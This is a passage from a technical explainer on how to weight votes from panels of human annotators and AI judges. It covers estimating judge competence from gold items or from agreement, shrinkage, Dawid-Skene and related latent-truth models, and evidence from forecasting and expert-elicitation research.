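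A panel with one judge at 90% and four at 70% falls in between.

| Panel | Majority vote | Best judge alone | Ideal weights | Who prevails under ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 90%, four at 60% | 78.6% | 90.0% | 90.0% | The best judge, always |
| One at 90%, four at 70% | 89.0% | 90.0% | 91.7% | The best judge, unless all four others disagree |
| One at 80%, four at 70% | 86.3% | 80.0% | 86.3% | The majority, always |

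Weighting improves a panel's verdicts only if it reverses more wrong majority verdicts than right ones. In a panel of five, it can't reverse any majority if the three smallest weights add up to more than the two largest. If four of the judges are each right 70% of the time, the fifth would have to be right more than 84.5% of the time before ideal weights let her and one colleague outvote the other three, and more than 96.7% of the time before they let her outvote all four.

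It is harder to say how often the ideal rule differs from a majority vote in general. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) found that, under some assumptions about how skill is distributed, following the most skilled judge alone is far more likely to be the ideal rule than simple majority, especially on large panels. Yet Grofman and colleagues, citing unpublished work, say that ideal weights don't improve much on majority voting when the group is large. Both can be true, because competences on a large panel are rarely close enough for simple majority to be exactly ideal, but if most judges are reasonably good, the majority is already right so often that better weights can correct few errors.

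Weights that change no verdicts can still be useful if the developer wants to know how confident to be in each verdict, for example to record probabilities instead of winners. On the panel with one judge at 80% and four at 70%, a three-to-two verdict is right 80% of the time if the best judge is in the majority, but only 58% of the time if the best judge is in the minority.

An experiment with AI judges supports including weaker judges for this purpose. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, compared full panels of 38 to 174 AI judges with the five most accurate judges from each, on four sets of comparisons with known answers. Li fitted the weights on half the items, corrected the resulting probabilities to match how often the panel was right, and tested them on the other half. Using only the top five raised log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, by 19% to 123%. Without the correction,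 however, removing weak judges sometimes improved the results. The advantage of keeping every judge therefore depended on having enough known answers to make the correction.

### Judges who are usually wrong

If the developer knows that a judge is right only 30% of the time on two-answer questions, it can reverse her verdicts and be right 70% of the time. The formula does this automatically, because it gives her a weight of log(0.3/0.7) = −0.847, the negative of a 70% judge's weight. Only a judge who is right exactly 50% of the time provides no information. The symmetry disappears with more than two answers, because a reliably wrong judge lets the developer rule out one answer but not identify which of the others is correct.

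Negative weights are dangerous when competence is only an estimate. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time and the developer tests her on ten items. About 17% of the time, she will get four or fewer right by chance. The developer would then give her a negative weight, which reverses her verdicts and makes them right only 40% of the time. On a test of 100 items, her chance of scoring below half drops to under 2%.

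Ignoring a judge who really is right only 30% of the time wastes some information, but reversing the judgments of one who is right 60% of the time adds errors. Ai and colleagues exclude judges who do worse than random guessing. Li keeps them, but uses a formula that brings a judge's weight close to zero when there is little evidence about that judge.

A score well below half is a reason to investigate. For example, an annotator may have read the scale backwards and entered −3 when she meant +3. Once someone explains the scale to her, her score would rise from 30% to 70%, and any negative weight still applied to her verdicts would reverse the correct ones.

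### A bound on the error

For a small panel, a developer can calculate the error rate exactly by listing every combination of votes. For a large one it is easier to use a bound, a figure that the error rate can't exceed. Berend and Kontorovich prove that with ideal weights

P(error) ≤ e^(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum of (p − ½) × log(p/(1 − p)) over all the judges.

They also prove a lower bound, which implies that the error rate can be very small only if Φ is large. Kontorovich later discusses a sharper upper bound from other researchers, and extends it to judges who recognize one answer better than the other. In the simple case it is

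P(error) ≤ ½ × the product of 2√(p(1 − p)) over all the judges.

Neither bound is very informative for a small panel. For one judge with 90% accuracy and four with 60%, the original bound is 59% and the sharper one is 28%, while the true error rate is 10%. For 50 judges with 70% accuracy, the bounds are 1.4% and 0.6%.

The sharper bound also lets us compare judges. Each judge multiplies the bound by 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.60 for a judge at 90%, 0.92 at 70%, 0.98 at 60% and exactly 1 at 50%. One judge at 90% therefore lowers the bound about as much as 25 judges at 60%, although her vote has only about five times the weight of one of theirs. A judge at 30% has the same factor as one at 70%, for the reason given above.

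These bounds hold only if each judge's competence is known exactly, the judges' errors are independent given the true answer, and the two answers are equally likely in advance (or the developer has added the prior odds as an extra judge).

### Assumptions to check before using the formula

The calculation assumes that there is one correct answer. Shapley and Grofman warn that their models don't apply where people's preferences differ so much that they could not agree, even in principle, on what makes one choice better than another. Where there is no independent standard, they suggest treating whatever an infinitely large electorate would choose as the correct answer. The mathematics then works, but competence means only skill at matching majority opinion.

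The developer must also know how competent each judge is on each kind of item. A judge who is right 80% of the time overall may be right less than half the time on items with misleading evidence, and her weight on those items should be negative. In practice, developers have to estimate competence from a limited number of test items. Berend and Kontorovich point out that no rule is then best for every possible set of true competences. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) warns that tuning weights and measuring their benefit on the same items overstates the gain.

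Judges who vote separately may still not be independent. Two annotators who never meet can make the same mistake because they read the same misleading article, and the formula would count that mistake twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of Condorcet's theorem that allows for such common causes. In that version, adding judges still helps, but the majority's accuracy levels off below 100%, because even a huge group fails when its members share misleading evidence.

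Finally, judges must report what they believe. They may have a reason not to, even when they only want the right result. In the encyclopedia's example, a juror on a panel of nine thinks the defendant is guilty. She reasons that her vote matters only if the other eight are split four to four. But in that case four competent people believe the defendant is innocent, which makes innocence more likely than she had thought, so she votes to acquit. If every juror reasons this way, they unanimously acquit someone they all believe is guilty, and no weighting of their votes can recover those beliefs.

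## Measure each judge against known answers

The log-odds formula needs each judge's competence, which developers have to estimate. The most direct way is to test judges on gold items, which are questions that already have accepted answers. But a test score is partly luck, and weights based on a lucky score can make a panel less accurate than a plain majority vote.

### From gold items to weights

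A careful developer would take five steps:

1. Choose gold items that resemble the real task, with the same mix of topics and difficulty. Judges should not be able to tell them from ordinary items, and AI judges should not have met the answers in training.
2. Give every judge the gold items under normal working conditions, and count the right and wrong answers.
3. Estimate competence separately for each topic that has enough gold items.
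4. Shrink the estimates, which means moving those that rest on little evidence toward a cautious value.
5. Compare the weighted vote with an equal vote on fresh gold items that played no part in setting the weights.

Staff labels are suitable gold answers when annotators stand in for the developer, but not always when the question is one of fact. If an AI judge knows more than the people who wrote the answers, its score will drop whenever it correctly disagrees with them.

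The crudest version of this procedure is a pass-or-fail test that gives everyone who passes an equal vote. OpenAI came close to this when it screened contractors for InstructGPT with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with staff. Screening takes little effort and keeps out people who can't do the job at all, but it treats similar judges very differently. Judges with competences of 74% and 76% have ideal weights of 1.05 and 1.15, yet a strict 75% cutoff would exclude the first and give the second the same vote as a judge at 95%. Short tests also misclassify people. If the pass mark is 15 out of 20, a judge who is right 80% of the time fails about one time in five, and a judge who is right 70% of the time passes about two times in five.

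### How much of a score is luck

Suppose a judge gets 40 of 50 gold items right. Her estimated competence is 80% and her estimated weight is log(40/10), or 1.39. The standard error of that weight is roughly √(1/correct + 1/wrong), or √(1/40 + 1/10) = 0.35. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so her ideal weight could plausibly be from 0.7 to 2.1, which corresponds to a competence of 67% to 89%.

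On the earlier panel with four judges at 70%, ideal weights could change a verdict only if the fifth judge was right more than 84.5% of the time. The interval for a score of 40 out of 50 includes 84.5%, so that score can't show whether she is above that threshold.

Suppose her true competence is 80%, so the majority should always win, and the developer already knows how good the other four are. She has about a 19% chance of getting 43 or more right by luck. If she does, her estimated weight would let her and one colleague overrule the other three, and the panel's accuracy would fall from 86.3% to 84.2%. Equal weights would avoid this mistake, and a test of 200 items would cut the chance of it to about 7%.

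Shrinkage limits the error in weights based on short tests. Li uses the weight log((correct + 1)/(wrong + 1)), which adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each judge's score. This is equivalent to assuming that, before the test, every competence from 0 to 100% was equally likely.

| Gold items right | Weight without shrinkage | Rough 95% interval | Weight with shrinkage |
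|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 1.39 | −0.8 to 3.6 | 0.92 |
| 40 of 50 | 1.39 | 0.7 to 2.1 | 1.32 |
| 400 of 500 | 1.39 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.38 |

All three judges were right 80% of the time, but the formula reduces the weight of the judge with five gold items by a third and that of the judge with fifty by only 5%. Without the formula, a judge who got five out of five would have infinite weight and decide every verdict. With it, her weight is log 6, or 1.79, and a judge who has taken no test has a weight of zero. More gold items are still needed, because shrinkage only lowers the weight for 43 out of 50 from 1.82 to 1.70, which is still just enough for the lucky judge and one colleague to overrule the other three.

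### One weight per judge or one per topic

A judge's overall score can hide large differences between topics, but scoring each topic separately leaves fewer gold items for each estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) measured this trade-off on a panel of seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several weaker open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge, by giving a probability for each option. A model's weight was proportional to e^s, where s is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answers on gold items, so confident mistakes lowered its weight the most.

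With five gold items per subject, giving each model a separate weight for each subject produced 85.9% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for a single overall weight per model. With fifty per subject, the subject weights were more accurate, at 87.4% compared with 86.8%.

Giving each judge a single overall weight can work worse than weighting all judges equally when some are specialists. Zheng and Zhang combined three real models with five artificial judges, each of which was very accurate on one subject and unreliable elsewhere. Equal weights gave 92.6% accuracy. Overall weights gave 89.4%, because the specialists lost weight for errors outside their subjects. Giving each judge a separate weight for each subject gave 94.2%.

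A developer with few gold items per topic can shrink each topic score toward the judge's overall competence instead of toward 50%. Suppose a judge who is usually right 80% of the time gets two of five tax questions right. From those five alone, her weight on tax would be log(2/3), or −0.41, and the developer would reverse her verdicts. Adding ten imaginary tax questions, answered at her usual rate of eight right and two wrong, raises the weight to log(10/5), or 0.69. She still gets less weight on tax than elsewhere, but five questions no longer override her overall record. The developer can try different numbers of imaginary questions and keep the one that works best on held-out items.

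### Estimated weights against equal weights

Economists have long faced the same problem when combining several forecasts of the same quantity. A simple average often does at least as well as weights chosen to minimize past errors, even though the weights ought to do better. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, and *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that simple averages have kept beating more complicated methods.

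Sampling error explains much of the puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits Smith and Wallis with showing that if the best weights are nearly equal, estimating them can add more error than it removes. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reviews research finding that the estimates can even be further from the best weights than equal weights are. This happened with the lucky judge on the panel of five. The same review adds that weights fitted to old data may no longer suit new data because conditions change. For AI judges, a model update or a new type of prompt could have that effect.

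Adjusting the weights may also bring little gain. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that two sets of weights must differ widely before the combined forecasts differ meaningfully.

Studies of expert panels give more support to weighting by skill. Since the late 1980s, Roger Cooke and others have used a method that tests experts on questions with known answers from their own field before asking about things nobody yet knows, such as the behavior of ice sheets. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The method scores experts on statistical accuracy (whether their ranges contain the truth as often as they should) and informativeness (how narrow the ranges are). An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff get zero weight.

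In an early comparison, Cooke's method scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison favored Cooke's method because it used the same questions and the same scoring formula both to set the weights and to test them.

To avoid testing weights on the same questions that set them, Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reanalyzed 33 later studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 gold questions. They set the weights on 80% of the questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies, compared with 32 when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. Their typical score fell from 3.4 times that of equal weights to 1.4 times.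 In one San Diego study, performance weights scored much better than equal weights on the questions used to set them (0.61 to 0.36), but less than half as well on held-out questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in 42.

The winning method is the one with the higher product of the two scores, and the gain came from informativeness. Across the 49 studies, statistical accuracy on held-out questions averaged 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Someone who mainly wants ranges that contain the truth at the stated rate could therefore reasonably prefer equal weights.

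Cooke devised the method and co-wrote both of these tests. Other researchers' results were less consistent. Colson and Cooke report that Clemen, who held out one question at a time, found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but no significant advantage in 40.

Cooke has a good reply to tests that hold out one question at a time, which is that removing a question always tilts the weights toward the experts who did badly on it. On short tests the tilt can be large. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the remaining tosses favor the first expert by four to one. The combined chance of tails drops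 to 32%, so the method looks bad at predicting the removed tail.

The results for forecasts and for expert panels probably differ because the experts were much more unequal than the forecasts. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's score for statistical accuracy was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. Even ten questions can reveal a gap that large. Huang and Lee suggest that economic forecasts, by contrast, may all have so little predictive power that their ideal weights are nearly equal, a possibility *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* also discusses.

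This helps to answer an objection that *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) attributes to Bolger and Rowe. They argue that ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert's ranges are reliable, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between experts would take 1,546 judgments. They may well be right about small differences, but performance weighting can succeed by picking out the few very good experts and ignoring the very bad ones. Cooke and colleagues report that its advantage on held-out questions was a factor of about 2.1 where the best expert scored above 0.5 for statistical accuracy, and only 1.2 elsewhere.

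AI panels show a similar pattern. Zheng and Zhang used MMLU-Pro and its easier predecessor, MMLU, to compare equal averaging with estimated subject weights. They tested both methods on a panel of three leading models and on the panel of seven, which added four mostly weaker ones.

| Panel and test | Equal averaging | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, MMLU | 93.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
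| Three models, MMLU-Pro | 86.0% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Seven models, MMLU | 92.1% | 94.3% | 93.5% |
| Seven models, MMLU-Pro | 83.8% | 87.8% | 88.0% |

Weighting helped most where the models were most unequal. Even the panel of three was uneven on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-5.4 scored 73.6% and the other two scored above 85%. But estimated weights never beat the best single model by as much as one percentage point, so most of the benefit came from undoing the harm of averaging in weaker models. Newer models have since replaced these, and the models were answering questions, which is slightly different from judging other models' answers.

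### Keep the best judges or the whole panel

If weak judges do so much harm, a developer might drop them. Li compared whole panels with their most accurate members, and the whole panels did better after a correction to the probabilities. Li also tested panels of the best 3 and the best 10 judges. All the panels used the shrunk weights described above. Before any further correction, the smaller panels did better on the two benchmarks in this table.

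| Method | JudgeBench (38 judges): accuracy | Log loss | RewardBench (104 judges): accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, all judges | 70.4% | 0.57 | 90.2% | 0.35 |
| Weighted vote, all judges | 73.9% | 1.22 | 93.6% | 0.41 |
| Weighted vote, best 10 | 78.5% | 0.80 | 95.8% | 0.26 |
| Weighted vote, best 3 | 80.3% | 0.50 | 95.7% | 0.20 |

Weighting the whole panel made it more accurate but badly overconfident, because the formula counts a shared mistake once for every judge who makes it. On JudgeBench, the full panel's log loss was above 0.69, the score for answering "50%" every time.

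After Li applied the correction fitted to known answers, the full panel of 53 judges had a lower log loss than the best three or the best five on all four benchmarks. On JudgeBench, it also beat a panel of nine judges, each from a different model family. The full panel had less of an advantage on LLMBar, which tests whether answers follow instructions. The best ten judges did about as well as all 53 on that benchmark, where two judges were right only 41% and 45% of the time. Li recommends dropping judges that are reliably right less than half the time, and those whose output is often unreadable, such as one that gave a usable verdict on only 54% of LLMBar items.

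There is a strong reason to doubt the corrected results, however. The correction raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 74% to 99.9%, and in another analysis it raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote from 70.4% to 100%. The correction only rescales the panel's combined score, and rescaling can't plausibly fix nearly every wrong verdict if the right answer is equally likely to be either option. The data probably coded the right answer the same way on every item, so the correction could learn to choose that option whatever the judges thought. The uncorrected results should be sound, because they depend only on how often each judge was right. But the penalty for keeping only five judges, given earlier as 19% to 123%, comes from the corrected results, so it is weak evidence for keeping weak judges.

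Li also tried a simpler correction, dividing the panel's log-odds by a single number. This can't favor one option over the other, so a coding problem should not affect it. On JudgeBench, it cut the full panel's log loss from 1.22 to 0.55 without changing any verdicts. The best three judges still had a slightly lower loss, 0.50, without correction. A developer should therefore correct for overconfidence, but has no good reason yet to assume that a full panel will beat a small one. Testing both on held-out items would show which does better.

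### Repeated questions as a substitute for gold items

Many comparisons have no accepted answer because people can reasonably prefer either output, so developers often have an expert check some of an annotator's work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how well this could work if an annotator either judges an item carefully or picks an output at random.

On a close call, even a careful annotator will often disagree with the expert. Suppose 60% of people would prefer the first answer, and the expert and the careful annotator each independently have a 60% chance of choosing it. They agree 52% of the time, while someone who guesses at random agrees with the expert 50% of the time, so each check does almost nothing to tell the careful annotator from the guesser. If 95% of people would prefer the first answer, the careful annotator agrees with the expert about 90%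 of the time, and the guesser is easy to spot.

Three of the four preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined had so many close calls that even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 checks per annotator. For someone who labels 1,000 items a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's labels. A developer who could pay experts to check that many might as well have them do the labeling, though their work would need checking too.

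Their alternative is to show annotators some items twice and check whether their answers match. If an annotator is careful on a share η of items, the two answers match with probability ½ + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ allows for careful people who change their minds. With δ at 0.1, someone who is always careful gives matching answers 95% of the time, someone who is careful on 80% of items does so 86% of the time, and someone who answers at random does so 50% of the time. These figures don't depend on how divided other people are, so when opinion is closely divided, the test needs fewer items than expert checking.

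But the test assumes that careless annotators answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer is careless but perfectly consistent. Someone who always clicks on the left is also consistent, unless the developer swaps the answers' positions the second time. The test also misses consistent misunderstandings. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and so never contradicts herself.

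Inconsistent ratings don't always mean the annotator is bad. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of very similar exchanges in PRISM that the same person had rated. The typical annotator gave ratings at least 15 points apart, on a 100-point scale, for 56% of their pairs. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A routine greeting gives people little to prefer or dislike, so the problem may be the question, and it would be an overreaction to give that annotator less weight on every topic.

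For AI judges, consistency can be even less informative, because a model with no randomness in its settings will usually repeat its mistakes. Swapping the order of the two answers is a better check. On JudgeBench, Li reports that the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a swap ranged from 40% (JudgeLM-7B) to 85% (o1-preview) for language-model judges. For reward models it was 99–100%, but they score each answer separately, so the order can hardly affect them even when their scores are wrong.

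When a question has a correct answer, consistency limits how accurate a judge can be. If a judge gives opposite verdicts on the same pair, one of them must be wrong. A judge who is consistent 40% of the time is therefore wrong at least 30% of the time on average, and one who is consistent 85% of the time is wrong at least 7.5% of the time. But a judge can also be consistent every time and always wrong, so repeated questions can only help a developer find judges who deserve less weight. Giving a judge more weight requires other evidence, such as gold items or comparisons with other judges.

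## Estimate competence when no answers are known

Gold items take work to create because someone has to establish the right answers, and for many tasks a developer has few or none. But the developer can still learn something about a judge's skill by comparing her verdicts with those of other judges. Two judges who work independently and are usually right will usually agree, so a judge who often disagrees with everyone else is probably making more mistakes. Latent-truth models use these patterns of agreement to estimate the unknown answers and the judges' competence together, from the verdicts alone.

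### Competence from agreement alone

Suppose judges A, B and C answer the same yes-or-no questions. The correct answer is "yes" for half the questions, and the judges' errors are independent. A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. We can work out how competent each judge is from these three figures alone.

Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so A and B agree with probability p_A × p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B). The algebra is easier with d = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses at random and 1 for someone who is always right. Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 then gives d_A × d_B.

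1. The three agreement rates give d_A × d_B = 0.48, d_A × d_C = 0.32 and d_B × d_C = 0.24.
2. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.32 and dividing by 0.24 cancels d_B and d_C and leaves d_A² = 0.64, so d_A is either 0.8 or −0.8.
3. If d_A is 0.8, then d_B is 0.6 and d_C is 0.4, and the competences are 90%, 80% and 70%.
4. If d_A is −0.8, the other signs flip too, and the competences are 10%, 20% and 30%.

Both solutions fit the data equally well, because three judges who are usually wrong agree with one another as often as three who are usually right. A developer who picked the wrong solution would flip the sign of every judge's weight and so reverse every verdict of the panel.

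The usual way to rule out this mirror image is to assume that most judges do better than chance. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, warn that their calculation may have no unique solution without this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for most tasks, but not for trick questions that fool most people. Using a few gold items to choose between the two solutions is safer. A judge who is right 90% of the time gets at least three out of five right about 99% of the time, while one who is right 10% of the time does so about 1% of the time. Five items can therefore show which solution is correct, though they are far too few to tell a 90% judge from an 80% judge.

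With three or more possible answers, agreement alone can rule out the mirror image. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) proves this for independent judges whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, as long as at least three of them differ from random guessing. On questions with four options, two judges who are each right half the time agree on a third of the questions, and so do two judges who are never right and pick a wrong answer at random. But three judges of the first kind all agree on 13.9% of questions, compared with 11.1% for three of the second kind. With two options, comparing three judges doesn't help, because a panel and its mirror image are unanimous equally often.

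The calculation needs a lot of shared questions. On 50 questions, the agreement rates above correspond to 37, 33 and 31 matches. If B and C matched on 27 questions instead of 31, which could easily happen by chance, the same steps would give A a competence of 119%. Even on 500 questions, chance variation in that one agreement rate could move A's estimate from about 84% to almost 100%. A larger panel helps because each judge's estimate then uses more pairs.

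Judges who share mistakes also look more competent than they are. Rozza and colleagues tested two methods from Ai and colleagues that estimate accuracy without known answers, one of which fits the estimates to how often each pair of judges agrees. On a panel of nine small language models, both methods ranked the models almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97 between estimated and true accuracy. But both overestimated every model's accuracy, the agreement method by an average of 14 percentage points and the other by 10. Estimates like these are a better guide to which judges should get more weight than to how far to trust the combined result.

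### The Dawid-Skene model

Real panels often have more than three judges, some judges skip items, and many favor one answer over another. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that handles all of this. They developed it to estimate how often clinicians recorded patients' details wrongly when nobody knew the correct ones.

Their model gives each judge a confusion table, which records how likely each verdict is for each true answer. The AI judge in an earlier example, which flagged 95% of harmful outputs but also 40% of harmless ones, has this table:

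| True answer | Verdict "harmful" | Verdict "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95% | 5% |
| Harmless | 40% | 60% |

If the developer knew the true answers, she could fill in the tables by counting. If she knew the tables, she could work out the probable answers with Bayes' rule. She knows neither, so she alternates between the two calculations, a procedure called expectation-maximization:

1. Choose starting values, for example by assuming that every judge is right 60% of the time.
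2. In the expectation step, treat the judges' tables as correct and calculate the probability of each answer to each item.
3. In the maximization step, treat those probabilities as correct and recalculate the tables. An item that is 70% likely to be harmful counts as 0.7 of a harmful item and 0.3 of a harmless one. Recalculate how common each answer is in the same way.
4. Repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing.

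Each round either raises the probability of the recorded verdicts under the model or leaves it unchanged.

To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each judge has a single competence instead of a full table, and that "yes" and "no" are equally common. Four judges vote on six items.

| Item | A | B | C | D | Probability of "yes" at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | 69% | 82% |
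| 2 | no | no | no | yes | 31% | 18% |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | 69% | 73% |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no | 31% | 27% |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 84% | 88% |
| 6 | yes | yes | no | no | 50% | 63% |

Every judge starts with an estimated accuracy of 60%, so each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5. On item 1, three votes against one give odds of 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 69%. Item 6 is tied, so its probability is 50%.

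Each judge's new competence is the average probability of the answers she gave. D's six answers have probabilities of 31%, 31%, 69%, 69%, 84% and 50%, which average 56%. A's average is 68%, and B and C each have 62%. A's vote now multiplies the odds by 2.17 and D's by 1.25. On item 6, B's and C's votes cancel out and A's outweighs D's, so "yes" is now 63% likely. The tie broke in favor of A's answer because A agreed with the others more often on other items.

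If the developer keeps going, the estimates settle at 100% for A, 83% for B, 67% for C and 50% for D. A would then have infinite weight and decide every item, based on only six items and no known answers. D would have no weight. Rozza and colleagues use the same one-number version of the model, starting at 60% and stopping when no estimate changes by more than one ten-millionth, or after 200 rounds. They avoid infinite weights by keeping every estimate between 2% and 98%. This doesn't prevent overconfidence, since a judge at 98% would still outvote the other three together here.

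The starting values matter because the procedure can settle on a bad solution that no small change would improve. When Rozza and colleagues used one answer from each of their nine models, they found such a solution in all ten random splits of their data. It gave the strongest models negative weights and was right only about 9% of the time. The procedure always reached this solution when every model started at 30%, and never when they all started at 60%.

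A common precaution is to try many starting points and keep the solution under which the verdicts are most probable. Here that would have selected the bad solution, which fitted the verdicts better than the good one. With eight sampled answers per model instead of one, 247 of 250 runs from different starting points reached the same good solution, and the other three fitted the data much worse.

Rozza and colleagues suggest checking how often their method's verdict matches the most popular answer, which requires no known answers. They fitted one version of the method, which treated a model's eight samples as a single piece of evidence, to all 84 possible panels of three models. It collapsed on 58 of them, with an average accuracy of 15.8%. On one split, the collapsed fits matched the most popular answer on an average of 17% of questions, compared with 67% for the others. Flagging every panel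 below 40% would have caught 54 of the 58 failures and wrongly flagged two of the other 26. A good weighted vote should sometimes overrule the most popular answer, but one that does so most of the time has probably failed.

### How much the estimated weights added

Rozza and colleagues tested the whole method on 1,560 questions, most of them multiple-choice and 120 of them arithmetic problems. Each of the nine models had at most three billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In each of ten splits, the researchers fitted the weights on half the questions and tested them on the other half.

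They separated keeping the full distribution of a model's answers from weighting the model, two improvements that are easy to confuse. A model that gives answer A five times out of eight and answer B three times is unsure, but a majority vote records only A. Keeping the full distribution gives five-eighths of the model's support to A and three-eighths to B. Weighting then determines how much that support counts.

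| What each model contributes | Equal weights | Weights from agreement | Weights from known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| The most common of eight answers | 63.1% | 74.7% | 73.4% |
| All eight answers | 71.4% | 76.9% | 76.2% |

Keeping the distributions raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, and weighting the models added another 5.5. The extra sampling did not explain the first gain, because the accuracy of equal voting stayed at 63.1% when only the most common of the eight answers was used. The size of each gain depends on which change is made first. If a developer weights the models while still using single answers, accuracy rises by 9.3 points, and keeping the distributions then adds 4.6.

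Weights from agreement did about as well as weights from known answers. They were 0.6 points ahead, with a plausible range from 0.6 points behind to 2.0 ahead once Rozza and colleagues allowed for chance in which questions they used to fit and test the weights. The developer would have gained little here by labeling the 780 questions used for fitting, though this doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good.

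The weighted panel scored 76.9%, about two points more than the best single model, which scored 75.0%. Most of this gain came from arithmetic, where that model was weak and others were strong. The panel beat it by 20 points there, but only matched it on the two largest sets of multiple-choice questions. The panel was also badly overconfident. It gave its chosen answers an average probability of 99.1%, so a developer who wants probabilities would still need known answers to correct them.

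### Difficult items and careless judges

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every item with the same true answer. In practice some items are harder than others, and a judge who gets only the hard ones looks worse than she is. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, gives each judge an ability and each item a level of ease:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability × ease))

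A judge with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, and 60% of the time on one with an ease of 0.2. As items get harder, the accuracy of every judge who does better than chance falls toward 50%.

This formula gives each judge a log-odds weight equal to ability times ease. A hard item therefore shrinks every judge's weight by the same factor, which makes the verdict less certain but doesn't change the winner. Difficulty still affects verdicts indirectly, because a mistake on a hard item lowers the estimate of a judge's ability less than a mistake on an easy one. A developer who ignored difficulty might underrate the specialists who get the hardest cases.

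MACE (Hovy et al., 2013) models annotators who sometimes don't read the question. For each question, an annotator either knows the true answer and reports it, or answers from a habit of her own, such as always clicking on the first option. The model estimates how often each annotator is careless and what her habit is.

Suppose an annotator is careless half the time and always picks the first answer when she is, but is always right when she pays attention. If each answer is right equally often, her accuracy is 75%. When she picks the second answer, she must have been paying attention, so she is certain to be right. When she picks the first, the odds that she is right are only 2 to 1. Applying the 75% figure to all her verdicts would overrate her when she picks the first answer and underrate her when she picks the second.

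A confusion table can represent this habit too. MACE needs fewer parameters, which matters when there are many options, but it leaves out mistakes by attentive people. If an attentive annotator misreads the instructions, MACE can only treat her as careless.

### A slope for each judge in pairwise comparisons

Feedback for training often consists of comparisons, and there may be no repeated question whose answer the judges all try to identify. Two recent methods score outputs as a standard reward model does, but let the effect of a gap in scores differ between judges:

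P(judge prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(slope × (score of i − score of j)))

A slope of 1 gives the standard model. When one output scores one point higher than another, a judge with a slope of 2 prefers it 88% of the time, while a judge with a slope of 0.2 prefers it only 55% of the time. The method estimates the scores and slopes together. Judges whose choices fit a single ranking get steep slopes and more influence on that ranking, and judges whose choices look random get slopes near zero.

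In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) call their version BT-sigma, after the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons it builds on. Eight small open models compared every pair of 16 summaries for each of 100 news articles. The researchers then measured how well the combined rankings correlated with human ratings. Averaging the models' preferences gave a correlation of 0.452. Fitting a single set of scores with the same slope for every judge raised it to 0.494, and giving each judge its own slope raised it to 0.505. About four-fifths of the gain came from requiring the comparisons to fit one ranking, and the rest from giving some judges more weight. Gemma-2-9B, the best of the eight judges, reached 0.504 on its own.

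The slopes do carry information about skill, since they had a correlation of 0.72 with the judges' agreement with human ratings. But they had a higher correlation, 0.90, with internal consistency, measured by how rarely a judge preferred A to B, B to C and then C to A. As with repeated questions, a judge who always prefers the longer summary would pass this test. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges consistently share such a bias, the method can't distinguish them from a minority who are right.

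Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use essentially the same model and prove under what conditions the data determine the scores and slopes. Their model also has a mirror image, because reversing the ranking and the sign of every slope leaves all the probabilities unchanged. They exclude it by requiring positive slopes. They also caution that a slope measures how sharply a judge discriminates along the model's learned ranking and should not be read as "a measure of objective correctness".

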